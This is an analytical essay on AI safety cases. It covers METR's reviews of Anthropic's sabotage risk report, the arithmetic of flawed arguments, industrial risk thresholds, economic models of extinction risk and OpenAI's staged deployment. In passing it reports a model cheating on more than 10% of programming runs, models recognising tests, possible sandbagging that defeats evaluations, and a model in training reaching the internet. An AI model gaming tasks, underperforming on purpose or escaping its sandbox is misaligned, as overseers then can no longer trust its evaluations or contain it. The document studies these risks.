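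Another problem with every inability argument is that the developer is working to create the abilities it assumes the model lacks, because awareness of context and skill at planning make a model more useful. The reviewers recommended that a safety case specify what observations would invalidate it.

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers did not claim that it was. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. But they suspected many of these problems after a first reading, so a developer could probably have found many of them by asking a few of its staff to look for flaws in the draft.

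### A review with access to the company

METR, the nonprofit that measures models' time horizons, has reviewed similar arguments from Anthropic with far more access. It began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR 2025). In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the new version.

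The report considers eight ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or influencing decisions in a major government. It concludes from four general claims that none of them adds much risk. METR judged the claims as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Yes |
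| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Yes |

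An assessment that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them, and METR was uncertain about this. METR expects that models can recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests. It also knew of misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, such as Opus 4.6 cheating in more than 10% of runs in one set of long programming tasks. METR did not consider this a sign of a coherent plan against people, but it left open whether the assessment had missed something worse. METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic on three of the eight routes to catastrophe, because the case against all three relied on this assessment.

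METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had at first considered this likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up on their answers, and METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

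A mistake found in one experiment can lower confidence in others. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly for a reason outside Anthropic's argument. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR (2026) wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. This is a good reason to believe the risk was low, but no developer can have this evidence before a model's first release. It is also much better evidence against frequent misbehaviour than against a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises.

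Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though METR reports having to rephrase only one minor point, to reveal less about Opus 4.6's training. The review also improved the argument. After Anthropic revised it, METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections to the original version.

### How small doubts add up

A reader who accepts each step of a safety case as very likely may still have good reason to doubt the whole. If an argument needs all of its n parts to be true, and they are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidences in the parts:

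P(all true) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Barrett and colleagues applied this to the claim that the developer would take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. They counted seven parts: three pieces of evidence, three reasons to think that each piece supports its claim, and one reason to think that the three claims together are enough. With illustrative confidences between 60% and 90% in the parts, the confidence in the whole was only about 17%. To reach 95%, each part would need

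0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. A simpler calculation gives almost the same figure. If the whole argument may contain at most 5% doubt, and the seven parts share it equally, each can have about 0.7%. This works even if the parts are not independent, because the chance that at least one part fails can never be greater than the sum of their separate chances.

A full safety case has many more than seven parts. The table shows the result for an argument with seventy, assuming the parts are independent.

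| Confidence in each part | Confidence in 7 parts together | Confidence in 70 parts together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | Less than 0.1% |
| 95% | 70% | 3% |
| 99% | 93% | 49% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

It is hard to be 99.9% sure of anything about how quickly a company will notice an attack that nobody has invented yet.

The calculation can be too pessimistic. The same team and budget may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown, so if one works well the others probably do too. In the extreme case where all the parts succeed or fail together, the whole argument is as certain as any one part. A developer who divides one vague step into five precise ones will also get a lower figure, although the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the method, allow assessors to adjust the result for this, and advise using such figures mainly for less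 critical systems. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to justify, but thought that producing them could improve a safety case.

Developers can gain much more from a different structure. If either of two independent arguments would be enough to establish a claim, the claim loses its support only when both fail. Two arguments that are each 78% likely to be sound give a chance of

1 − 0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 95%

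that at least one is. This is a far easier standard than 99.3% for each of seven parts.

The arguments have to fail for different reasons, though. If there is a 5% chance that a model recognises all its tests and behaves well in them, arguments that rely on those tests cannot raise confidence above 95%, however many there are. DeepMind's argument needs to show only that Gemini lacks either stealth or situational awareness. This gives double protection only if a model needs both abilities to scheme, and a model that deliberately underperformed could undermine both sets of tests at once. An argument based on tests gains more from a second argument based on something else, such as physical limits on what the model can reach.

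### When the argument is wrong

A system may still be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. For example, a developer can correctly conclude that a model is harmless while misunderstanding why. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, we therefore need to know both how likely the argument is to be wrong and how likely a catastrophe would be if it were.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

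P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the risk at one in a million gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the reported figure.

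| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 20% | About 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 920 |

As with the waterworks proof, checking the argument until a flaw is ten times less likely cuts the overall risk to about a ninth, while making the claimed risk a thousand times smaller barely changes it. Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument hardly matters when the claimed risk is already as high as 1 in 1,000. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a more extreme case, a talk on the risks of physics experiments in which the speaker mentioned probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is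 reliable enough to justify a figure that low, even if the physics is sound.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in a report could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims. But they argue that when a report puts the risk at one in a million, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower.

People can roughly estimate the chance of a flaw in a safety argument from how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 articles if every article received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed articles are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common than that. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the cases researchers have checked, even though lives depend on it. About 11% of the statistical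 results in a sample of articles from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures come largely from medicine, and nobody has comparable ones for AI safety cases. But a 1% chance of a serious flaw looks optimistic for a safety case, which is usually longer than a journal article and often written to a deadline for a company that hopes for a particular answer.

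Ord and colleagues also divide the question into three, about the background theory (T), the model that applies it to the case at hand (M) and the calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

In DeepMind's argument, the theory is that a schemer needs both stealth and situational awareness, the model is the description of how staff use and supervise Gemini, and the test scores correspond to the calculations. The reviewers mostly criticized the theory and the model, so repeating the tests would have done little to answer them.

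The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what people would believe without the argument, and for advanced AI they disagree widely. Readers who accept Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity would set this number close to 1, so a 1% chance of a flaw in the safety case for such a system would mean about a 1% chance of extinction. Readers who expect AI to behave like other technologies might set it at one in a million, and then the same chance of a flaw would hardly matter. Two people can therefore accept the same safety case and still differ by a factor of thousands on the risk, and the formula can't be used to settle their disagreement.

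A second, independent argument also helps here. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, there is a one in 10,000 chance that both are flawed, and the overall risk in the original example drops from one in 10,000 to about one in 500,000. But if a tenth of the possible flaws would affect both arguments, the risk drops only to about one in 85,000.

### Three estimates from history

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether an explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument that it would not in 1946, a year after the first test. They calculated that heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, so the reaction would die out. They also wrote that further work was highly desirable because the argument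 was complex and had a weak experimental basis. In terms of the formula, they gave a very low P(X | A) and admitted some doubt about A.

The atmosphere did not ignite, but this one success is weak evidence that such arguments are reliable. An argument with a 10% chance of a serious flaw would also usually reach the right conclusion, and if this one had been wrong, no one would have survived to observe the failure.

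A similar calculation went wrong in the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954. Scientists from Los Alamos expected this hydrogen bomb to release about as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the equivalent of about 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up much of the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced more fuel for the explosion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Checking the arithmetic could not have caught this mistake, because the designers had left the reaction out of their model. A safety argument with such an omission holds only if its margin is larger than the resulting error, and here the true figure was two and a half times the expected one.

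The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA lost Challenger on the programme's 25th flight. Over the whole programme, it lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

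A calculation shows how much the managers should have learned. Suppose someone was 99% confident in the figure of 1 in 100,000 and gave the remaining 1% to the engineers' figure. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 0.025% at the managers' rate and 22% at the engineers'. After the accident, the probability that the engineers were right is therefore

(0.01 × 0.22) / (0.01 × 0.22 + 0.99 × 0.00025) ≈ 90%

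When something supposedly almost impossible happens, a flaw in the safety argument is usually a better explanation than bad luck. Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and Feynman criticised officials for treating the safe return of those flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable. METR's reliance on weeks of public use is more defensible because METR knew of no near miss on that scale, but a developer who counted a narrowly avoided disaster as another success would be making the same mistake.

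One cannot estimate an error rate from three famous cases, especially since people remember two of them, Castle Bravo and Challenger, because they went wrong. The cases do show that mistakes can arise outside the calculation, as when scientists leave out a reaction or managers do not share their engineers' view of the risk.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would require such arguments before a reinforcement learning run continues. Making them at that stage is harder than making them about a finished model. An inability argument has to cover abilities that the run is meant to improve, so a test from last week may be out of date. A trustworthiness argument has to allow for further training that may change the model's behaviour in unexpected ways, as happened with emergent misalignment.

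There is also little time for review. A single round of review of DeepMind's argument took three months, which did not include a reply from DeepMind to the finished objections. METR needed about three weeks with access to Anthropic's staff, for a model already in public use. Pausing a training run that long would leave expensive computers idle. Evaluators inside the company could speed up the review, but they would still have to examine the argument as well as the test scores.

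OpenAI treats full safety cases for training as an aspiration, but an incomplete one can still be useful if the developer does not present it as complete. Before a run continues, the developer can list the claims it relies on, identify the weakest, and write down which results would make it stop. It can also predict what the model will and will not be able to do by the next decision. METR complained that Anthropic's report contained too few predictions that could turn out false. A developer could check such predictions within weeks during training, and if they kept failing, it would have a reason to stop before anyone found the flaw in its argument.

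## How high should the bar be, and who should set it?

A safety case can establish at most that a risk is below some limit, so somebody has to choose that limit. AI developers have mostly set levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and have rarely set a limit on risk itself.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. For example, a company might refuse to release any model that adds more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a company must add safeguards or gather more evidence. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

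Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. The danger from a model depends on its abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. A company that states its limits as probabilities of harm can be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds for the two may unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

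Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test what a model does, but nobody can reliably estimate the resulting risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about terrorists. A risk threshold also gives a company a reason to lower its estimate to get under the limit. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that one person estimates the chance of obtaining the ingredients and another the chance of releasing the weapon.

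Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company accepts an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year and expects 20 groups a year to seek a model's help with a biological weapon. A model that gives each group a 1 in 200,000 chance of success adds exactly that much risk, so it is the most capable model the company can release without safeguards. A model that raises each group's chance to 1% would need safeguards that stop 99.95% of the attempts. But if there are actually 200 such groups, the company has set its capability threshold ten times too high. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform these decisions for now, but not determine them.

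### What other industries accept

Engineers and regulators in older industries have had to put numbers on tolerable risk, and the numbers differ widely.

| Risk | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| A failure that stops an airliner from flying and landing safely (United States) | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Damage to a reactor's core (United States) | About 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Death of a worker (Britain) | Intolerable above 1 in 1,000 per year |
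| Death of a member of the public (Britain) | Intolerable above 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Death of either (Britain) | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million per year |

Regulators based the airliner figure on past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could cause a serious accident, and divided the 1 in 10 million by 100 to get a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour for each.

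The target for reactors is much looser, partly because core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. The containment building is designed to keep the radioactive material in. With about 400 reactors worldwide, a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year would still mean core damage somewhere about once every 25 years.

Britain's risk limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Workers have some choice about their job and are paid for it, but people who live near a factory have the risk imposed on them. Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule keeps an operator from stopping as soon as it gets under the limit, though critics call it vague.

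A risk limit also means little unless it specifies which risks it covers. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit is more than three times as high but allows about the same total risk. An AI company could do the opposite by dividing one catastrophe into many scenarios and staying under the limit for each, even if their combined risk exceeded it.

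Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry. They found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few have systematically compared costs and benefits. The limits are therefore better evidence of what institutions have been willing to accept than of what is right.

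### Figures for an AI catastrophe

In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell bases a limit for AI risk on nuclear power. He suggests that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The interview also includes AI company heads' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, such as 25% from Dario Amodei and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. Pichai's 10%, if spread over ten years, is about 1% a year, which is a million times Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million.

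Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American target for core damage, so starting from that target would make his limit a thousand times looser. On the other hand, he treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, although it would kill eight billion people. A regulator who accepts a one in a million chance per year of 1,000 deaths allows 0.001 expected deaths per year. Applying the same allowance to extinction gives a limit of about 1 in 8 trillion per year, which no safety argument is reliable enough to support.

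The AI Futures Project has proposed a very different number. According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, it gives as an example a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that stayed exactly at this cap for a year would run a risk of

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

which is about ten million times Russell's looser limit. The proposal makes sense only against the group's view of the alternative. In its worked example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

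Christiano doubts that anyone can calculate such a probability. In a November 2026 lecture, he said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, but that no quantitative model yields a figure and no reference class of similar events shows whether it is 10% or 50%. He said that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. He thinks that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry a risk "like a coin flip". He hopes that the real probability is much lower because developers will be more careful, but still considers it exceptionally high. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking for himself.

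If he is right, assessors could not enforce a cap of 1% a month the way an inspector enforces a speed limit. Two competent assessors could look at the same evidence and report 0.1% and 10%. The exact limit doesn't matter to someone who believes the risk is 10%, because that is far above every industrial standard, but it matters a great deal to someone who believes the risk is one in a million. Britain would consider a one-in-a-million risk of one person's death broadly acceptable, while Russell would consider the same risk of everyone's death at least 100 times too high.

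### Growth against extinction

Economists ask what people would get in return for the risk. Chad Jones (2024) imagined a planner who can use AI to speed up economic growth, but each year of use carries the same risk of extinction. The planner has to decide when to stop using it.

Let g be the growth rate with AI, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and u(c) the wellbeing that people get from consumption c, which starts at 1. For simplicity, assume that there is no growth without AI. After T years of use, expected wellbeing is

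e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

Another year is worthwhile as long as the gain from growth is greater than the expected loss of life, so the planner should stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It increases as people get richer, because another car or holiday adds less and less to a life that is already comfortable.

Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk that everyone dies is 1% a year, and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, this happens after 40 years. People are then about 55 times richer, but the accumulated risk is 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that wellbeing is a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption, the planner should stop after four and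 a half years. People are then 57% richer, and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

Changing the assumption about how much people value additional wealth lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to one in 23. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same sensitivity in a different model. When extra consumption loses its value faster than in the logarithmic case, the planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI accelerates growth.

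The answer changes again if AI can also make people live longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises Jones's finding that the planner should then tolerate a much higher risk. Extra years of life don't become less valuable in the way that extra cars do, and the planner is now weighing a risk of death against the chance of longer life.

Bostrom takes this argument much further. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence might stop ageing and reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

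(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

that is, when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Doing nothing is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day. The comparison corrects arguments that treat the world without superintelligence as safe. But the 97% figure is based on average lifespan, which is dominated by a small chance of an enormously long life. Someone who preferred 40 fairly certain years to a 3% chance of 1,400 would not be making an arithmetic mistake. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, although people could launch later, when the risk might be lower. Bostrom later addresses both points by giving additional years less value and including the option to wait.

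### When to stop waiting

People can apply the earlier rule for a pause one year at a time, waiting another year whenever the expected fall in risk outweighs the harm from the delay. For example, if a year of safety research would reduce the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, and the delay would do as much harm as raising that chance by half a point, people should wait.

If only existing people count, a year's delay could plausibly be as bad as a half-percentage-point increase in the chance that everyone dies. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population each year. If superintelligence would have saved two-thirds of them, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.5% of the population, the same expected number as from the added risk.

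The rule also determines when to stop waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and safety research removes a fifth of what remains each year. The risk falls by 2 percentage points in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.28 in the third. In the eighth year it would fall by only 0.42 points, too little to justify the delay, so people should launch after seven years, at a risk of about 2.1%. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly research reduces the danger. If research removed only 3% of the remaining risk each year, even the first year's reduction of 0.3 points would not justify the delay, and people should launch at once with a 10% risk. If it removed 80% a year, they should wait two years and accept a risk of 0.4%. In Bostrom's model too, very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, and most of the best delays are shorter than ten years.

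If future generations also count, and their lives are together worth 99 times as much as those of people alive today, extinction would destroy 100 times as much value as it would if only people alive today counted. A year's delay would hardly harm future people, so the harm from delay falls to about a hundredth of what it was relative to the loss from extinction.

| Whose interests count | Cost of a year's delay, in percentage points | Best wait | Risk accepted at the end |
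|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | 0.5 | 7 years | 2.1% |
| Existing and future people | 0.005 | 27 years | 0.024% |
| Existing and future people, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.105 | 14 years | 0.44% |

The last row matters because waiting can also endanger future generations. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that superintelligence might have prevented could destroy humanity during the wait. If there were no such dangers and the future were worth a million times as much as the present, the best wait would be 69 years, and almost everyone who is now middle-aged would be dead by then. Bostrom acknowledges his earlier result that very long delays can be best when all possible future people count, but leaves that perspective to later work.

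Olle Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician, considers Bostrom's paper a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This makes sense if safety research progresses fastest when researchers have the actual system to work with, as Amodei also believes, and if the system is not already dangerous during the pause. Bostrom also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

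All of these calculations depend on how fast safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan examines a regulator who has to write rules without knowing that rate. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a cap close to 1% and to delay development by at most 12 months, since a rival might need only about a year to catch up. Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate how the two promises interact but are not forecasts.

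In this scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator can allow 30. Without any safety research, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the cap, and researchers would have to halve it almost six times to meet the cap. If they used all of the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task would take about 17. That leaves 13 months, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is only slightly more than half as productive, the task takes all 30 months and leaves no time for development. If it is less productive than that, no policy can meet both the cap and the 30-month limit.

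Gan also tests a policy of doing the safety research first and developing the model later, when more computing power is available. At the lowest research productivity for which this policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A regulator who is unsure about productivity therefore has to decide in advance whether to cap the risk and accept a longer delay if the research is unproductive, or fix the dates and accept more danger.

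### Levels and limits at OpenAI

The rules companies use contain much less arithmetic. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

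OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This phrase serves as a risk threshold, but OpenAI's announcement gives no number. An internal group of safety leaders assesses the remaining risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even with these conditions, the bar depends partly on what the least careful competitor releases. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem with limits on added risk, because each company could excuse its own recklessness by expecting the others to be reckless.

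In August 2026, while assessing whether Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Much of that framework dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

In November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. It argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. They would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each limit.

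OpenAI would define these limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, together with other evaluations. Passing the first limit would depend on monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In his essay for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki suggests that one milestone could be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He worries that AI might produce many improvements in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

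The proposal's advantage is that developers would agree on a stopping point before they reach it. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. A condition such as "better monitoring" would be too vague to apply. A usable one might require a monitor to catch 99% of planted sabotage while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest work, on tasks chosen by an outside group. The monitor would also have to work as well on misbehaviour that nobody had planted.

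thezvi objects that perplexity covers only pretraining and so leaves out at least half of what matters. A company could stop just short of the limit and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning. Supporters reply that a perplexity limit is still better than a limit on computing power, because it also reflects improvements in how efficiently developers use their chips.

Comparing laboratories is harder still, because their models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. One divides it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and the other into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 200 for both, so they predict the text equally well, but the second model has the worse score per token. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting the loss per byte,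 which would solve this problem but would not remove the effect of the training data. Pachocki notes that the score on OpenAI's internal code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

Microsoft could make a direct comparison because it already used the same tokens as OpenAI and got permission to use OpenAI's test text. If every company had that text, some could train on it, deliberately or by accident, but if only one party had it, the others would have to trust that party with their models or results.

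Companies normally want good scores, but a company close to a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could train the model on less text of the type the test uses, then make up the gap later. An inspector would therefore need access to the training data and the finished model as well as the reported score.

According to thezvi, Anthropic says it prefers capability evaluations, but he complains that it hasn't named a concrete alternative. He adds that American securities law may prevent the company from publishing comparable figures until December, because it has just sold shares to the public.

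### Who may accept a risk for everyone

People who distrust an airline can choose not to fly, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The people who decide to run this risk therefore also decide for those who would refuse it. Russell accuses the large technology companies of gambling with the future of the human species, as Fortune (2026) reports. If the British distinction between workers and the public applied to AI, the limit should be at the strict end, because most people never agreed to the risk and have little say in it.

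Available evidence suggests the public would not accept the risks some developers describe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a one in ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is a journalist's judgement, though people's ordinary behaviour supports it. In a poll of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute alongside its 2025 statement, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it had been proven safe and controllable, or none at all. The institute campaigns for such a prohibition. Because the question did not mention a probability, the poll shows that most respondents wanted evidence first, but not whether they would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 or only 1 in a billion.

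People could also disagree about the number for good reasons. Suppose success would give everyone 20 more years of life. By Bostrom's rule, someone who expects to live another 60 years should accept a risk of up to 25%, while someone with eight years left should accept up to 71%. An old or seriously ill person may reasonably want to hurry, and a young parent to wait. Bostrom's comparison with surgery does not resolve this disagreement, because a surgeon operates only on a patient who consents.

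Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, including over treatments that might save other people's lives. A majority vote would be more practical, but a majority in one country would be accepting a risk for the rest of the world, and future generations cannot vote. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, and suggest public consultation as one way to involve the people affected. Russell told NDTV that he wants governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Governments could decide how much risk is tolerable even without reliable estimates of how large the risk is.

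OpenAI partly agrees, writing that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. It also intends to build voluntary standards with other laboratories now, with or without government support, and to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Voluntary standards may be the fastest way to get any common limit, but they let the companies decide how much risk everyone else will bear. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, its own leadership makes that decision.

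## How can trust be extended in steps, and withdrawn?

A company can extend trust to a model in steps, giving it more access as good evidence comes in. That trust is provisional only if the company also reduces access when the evidence is bad. Otherwise, the tests affect only how soon the model gets full access. AI developers had several reasons to withdraw access in 2026, and their responses are the best evidence so far of how such schemes work in practice.

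### From the sandbox to the public

In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each transition. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, people and organisations outside the company gain access. OpenAI relies most on containment at the start, when it knows least about the model's alignment. Containment has to loosen as access widens, so safety then depends more on alignment and monitoring.

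| Stage | What the model gets | Evidence OpenAI looks for | What led OpenAI to withdraw or refuse trust in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in a sandbox, without live internet access | The sandbox withstands deliberate attacks, and monitors can follow what the model does | A model in training reached the internet |
| Internal use | Possible access to the wider internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment results and safeguards good enough for this access | New kinds of failure during long tasks |
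| Public release | Use by outside people and organisations | Safeguards against severe harm, and alignment results that meet the company's standard | Worse alignment results than the previous model's |

OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This finds some of the weaknesses before a model in training does. But a new frontier model may become stronger during training than the models that tested the sandbox, so a sandbox that passes early in a training run deserves less confidence near the end.

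Moving a model from research to internal use is a bigger step than it looks, because the company relies on evidence of alignment from a setting where the model could do little harm to justify giving it access to real systems. OpenAI therefore monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions on safeguards.

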